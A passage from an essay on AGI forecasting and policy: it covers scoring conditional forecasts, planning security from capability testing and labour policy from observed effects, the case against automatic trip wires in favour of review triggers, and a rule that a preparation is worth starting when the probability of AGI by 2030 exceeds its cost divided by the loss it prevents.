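The 50% would still be correct as a conditional forecast, so the forecaster should record whether the condition held before scoring it. Otherwise, a warning that led to a slowdown would count as a mistake. The condition also needs a strict definition, so that a forecaster whose date passes can't excuse the miss by calling any minor regulation a slowdown.

### From readings to decisions

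Sarma and colleagues want security measures to be based on what AI can do, which requires testing models before release. Their reason is that a dangerous model can do harm before many people use it. Test results still need interpretation, since a new ability may help defenders as much as attackers, or practical obstacles may keep people from using it. Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines when planning security measures.

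Labour policy can follow observed effects, such as job losses and changes in wages and productivity. The Economy rows of the table are weak evidence about AGI, but they are the right ones for deciding when to expand retraining. Support for research, technical education and infrastructure should stay steady, because these take years to produce results and are expensive to stop and restart. Some investments are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, including experts inside government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums where countries can coordinate.

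Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires", which attach an automatic response to each threshold. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests meant to last for years, and no single achievement changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute their meaning when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

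They do recommend triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. These triggers are compatible with the warning if crossing one starts a review with a deadline, and the review decides what to do. Someone first has to decide how to measure each threshold, because the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads could pass 50% without everyone agreeing that AI had automated half of AI research.

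The serious objection to waiting for evidence is that it may arrive too late. Better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up, while automation could eliminate jobs suddenly. Sarma and colleagues accept this, and advise building the capacity early and using observed effects only to decide when to activate it. They also concede that many of their proposals would not be ready in time under the shortest timelines. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that it matters little in practice whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030, because a programme that takes three years to build might be ready by the later date but not the earlier one.

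Starting early also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues note that hasty regulation can favour large companies over new ones and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was missed, and that appeals to catastrophe can be used to justify almost any spending. A rough calculation makes the trade-off explicit. If a preparation costs *c*, takes until 2030 to complete, and would prevent a loss of *L* if AGI had arrived by then, it is worth starting now when the probability of AGI by 2030 is greater than *c*/*L*.

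A preparation that would prevent losses of ten times its cost is worth starting at any probability above 10%, so the example forecast of 24% already justifies it. One that would prevent losses of only three times its cost requires a probability of at least 33%. It would not be worth starting today, but it would be after the good result on messy work raised the forecast to 34%. The required probability is lower for a preparation that would also be useful without AGI, such as a better system of unemployment insurance.
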